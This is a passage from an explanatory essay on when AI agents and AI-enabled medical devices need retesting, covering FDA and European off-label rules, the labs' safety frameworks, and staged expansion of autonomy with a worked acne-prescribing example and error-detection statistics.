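The method allows an upgrade only if the evidence meets a standard the maker committed to before knowing the result. It suits changes the maker can describe in advance, so it is less helpful for a general-purpose model, which may gain abilities its developer did not plan.

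The plan doesn't cover off-label use, and under American rules such a use doesn't count as intended just because the maker knows doctors use its device that way. In Europe, according to Onitiu and colleagues, makers must watch for off-label use after sale, investigate whether the risks are still acceptable and act if they aren't. The European approach gives makers a reason to learn from actual use, while the American one protects doctors' freedom but leaves more evidence uncollected.

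*Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* criticises the FDA for relying mostly on guidance that isn't legally binding. Guidance is easier to revise as the technology changes, but patients can be less sure that makers will follow it.

### When AI laboratories test again

No comparable approval process determines when most AI agents need new tests. The leading laboratories set their own triggers for new tests in safety frameworks, which are policies for checking whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack.

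The mid-2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated. Better tools could contribute to those improvements, but adding one tool or permission did not itself trigger an assessment.

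OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered new frontier models and agents that substantially advanced what AI could do. It also covered significant changes in how OpenAI deployed an existing model, including major new features, if they made an earlier safety report no longer applicable. A new tool could therefore require new tests without a new model, but OpenAI had to judge whether the change was significant enough.

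Neither policy therefore required a new test for every added tool or permission, partly because both concern catastrophic risks. Permission to issue refunds doesn't make an agent better at designing weapons, so neither policy would give much reason to retest it, even though mistaken refunds could seriously harm a shop.

System cards for agents are rare, but they suggest that laboratories sometimes test agents as products in their own right. OpenAI published one for ChatGPT Agent in 2025, for example. That agent combined several new tools with newly trained abilities, so its card doesn't show that a new tool alone would have led to the same tests.

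A laboratory also can't test every tool its customers might connect. A platform with 1,000 tools has 499,500 possible pairs, before counting longer combinations or different permissions. Customers may also connect an agent to internal software the laboratory has never seen. A workable trigger for testing therefore has to depend on what a tool lets the agent do. A second tool for reading calendars may need only a quick check, while the first tool that can delete records or move money needs thorough tests.

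Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) divide this work among several parties. Their report came out of an international meeting in Singapore and had more than 100 contributors from AI companies, governments and universities. Agent developers would build the test environments, the organisations that deploy agents would decide how much autonomy to grant and when to expand it, and independent evaluators would check the results. They recommend reassessing approval while the agent is in use, because an agent with memory can gradually change after testing.

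These recommendations are voluntary, and according to the report, testing and deployment have fewer established technical practices than other stages. The recommendations would still fill a gap in the laboratories' frameworks. The company that gives an agent access to its database is usually the only party that knows both what the agent can change and how much harm a mistake would do.

### Widening in stages

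A developer can allow a new use under close supervision and relax the supervision as evidence accumulates, rather than blocking the use or allowing it everywhere. Bengio and colleagues describe a version of this from Amazon's cloud business, called "progressive autonomy deployment". Agents start with mandatory human oversight and can gain autonomy over time, but they automatically lose some of it after a security event.

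For a made-up medical example, imagine that a state lets a company's AI prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Oversight changes with the number of patients:

- **First 100 patients:** a physician approves every prescription before it is issued.
- **Up to the 500th patient:** a physician reviews the prescriptions afterwards.
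- **After that:** a physician checks a sample every week.

The stages provide evidence while limiting harm. Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake for 1 patient in 200, and physicians recognise every mistake they see. They would have about a 39% chance of finding at least one in the first 100 patients (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) and a 92% chance in the first 500. The next 400 patients would include two mistakes on average, which physicians would find only after the prescriptions had been issued. That may be acceptable for learning the error rate of treatments applied to the skin, but it would be much harder to justify for isotretinoin, the acne drug that can cause severe birth defects.

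A clean record would also leave some uncertainty. By the 3/n rule, 100 patients without a serious mistake are compatible with a serious error rate of up to 3%, and 500 with up to 0.6%. A developer should therefore decide in advance how many mistakes would stop the expansion. If supervision is relaxed after 100 patients regardless of how many mistakes the AI made, the stages limit early harm but don't make its autonomy depend on its performance.

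The physicians' reviews can fail too. People who approve one sensible prescription after another may stop looking closely, and Anthropic fears the same happens with approval prompts. A pilot could test this by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions, which software would block from reaching patients, and counting how many the physicians catch. A review of paperwork would also miss mistakes that show up only later, such as a treatment that irritates the skin, unless someone follows up with patients.

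Weekly samples can reveal a problem that appears after the early stages, perhaps because of a software update or a change in who uses the service. If an update caused mistakes in 5% of prescriptions, a random sample of 20 would have about a 64% chance of including at least one mistake. If the rate were only 0.5%, the chance would be less than 10%, so a small sample could miss a gradual decline.

The stages in this example increase the AI's autonomy while its list of treatments stays short. Comet, by contrast, opened to more groups every few weeks, even as its use shifted towards careers and learning. Adding people in stages helps a company manage demand, but it provides evidence of safety only if someone checks the results before the next stage.

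Changing one thing at a time also makes failures easier to explain. If the company in the example added oral medicines in the same week that physicians stopped reviewing every case, a rise in mistakes could come from either change. The record with skin treatments would be weak evidence of performance with the new drugs, so the company would have good reason to start again with a physician approving each prescription.
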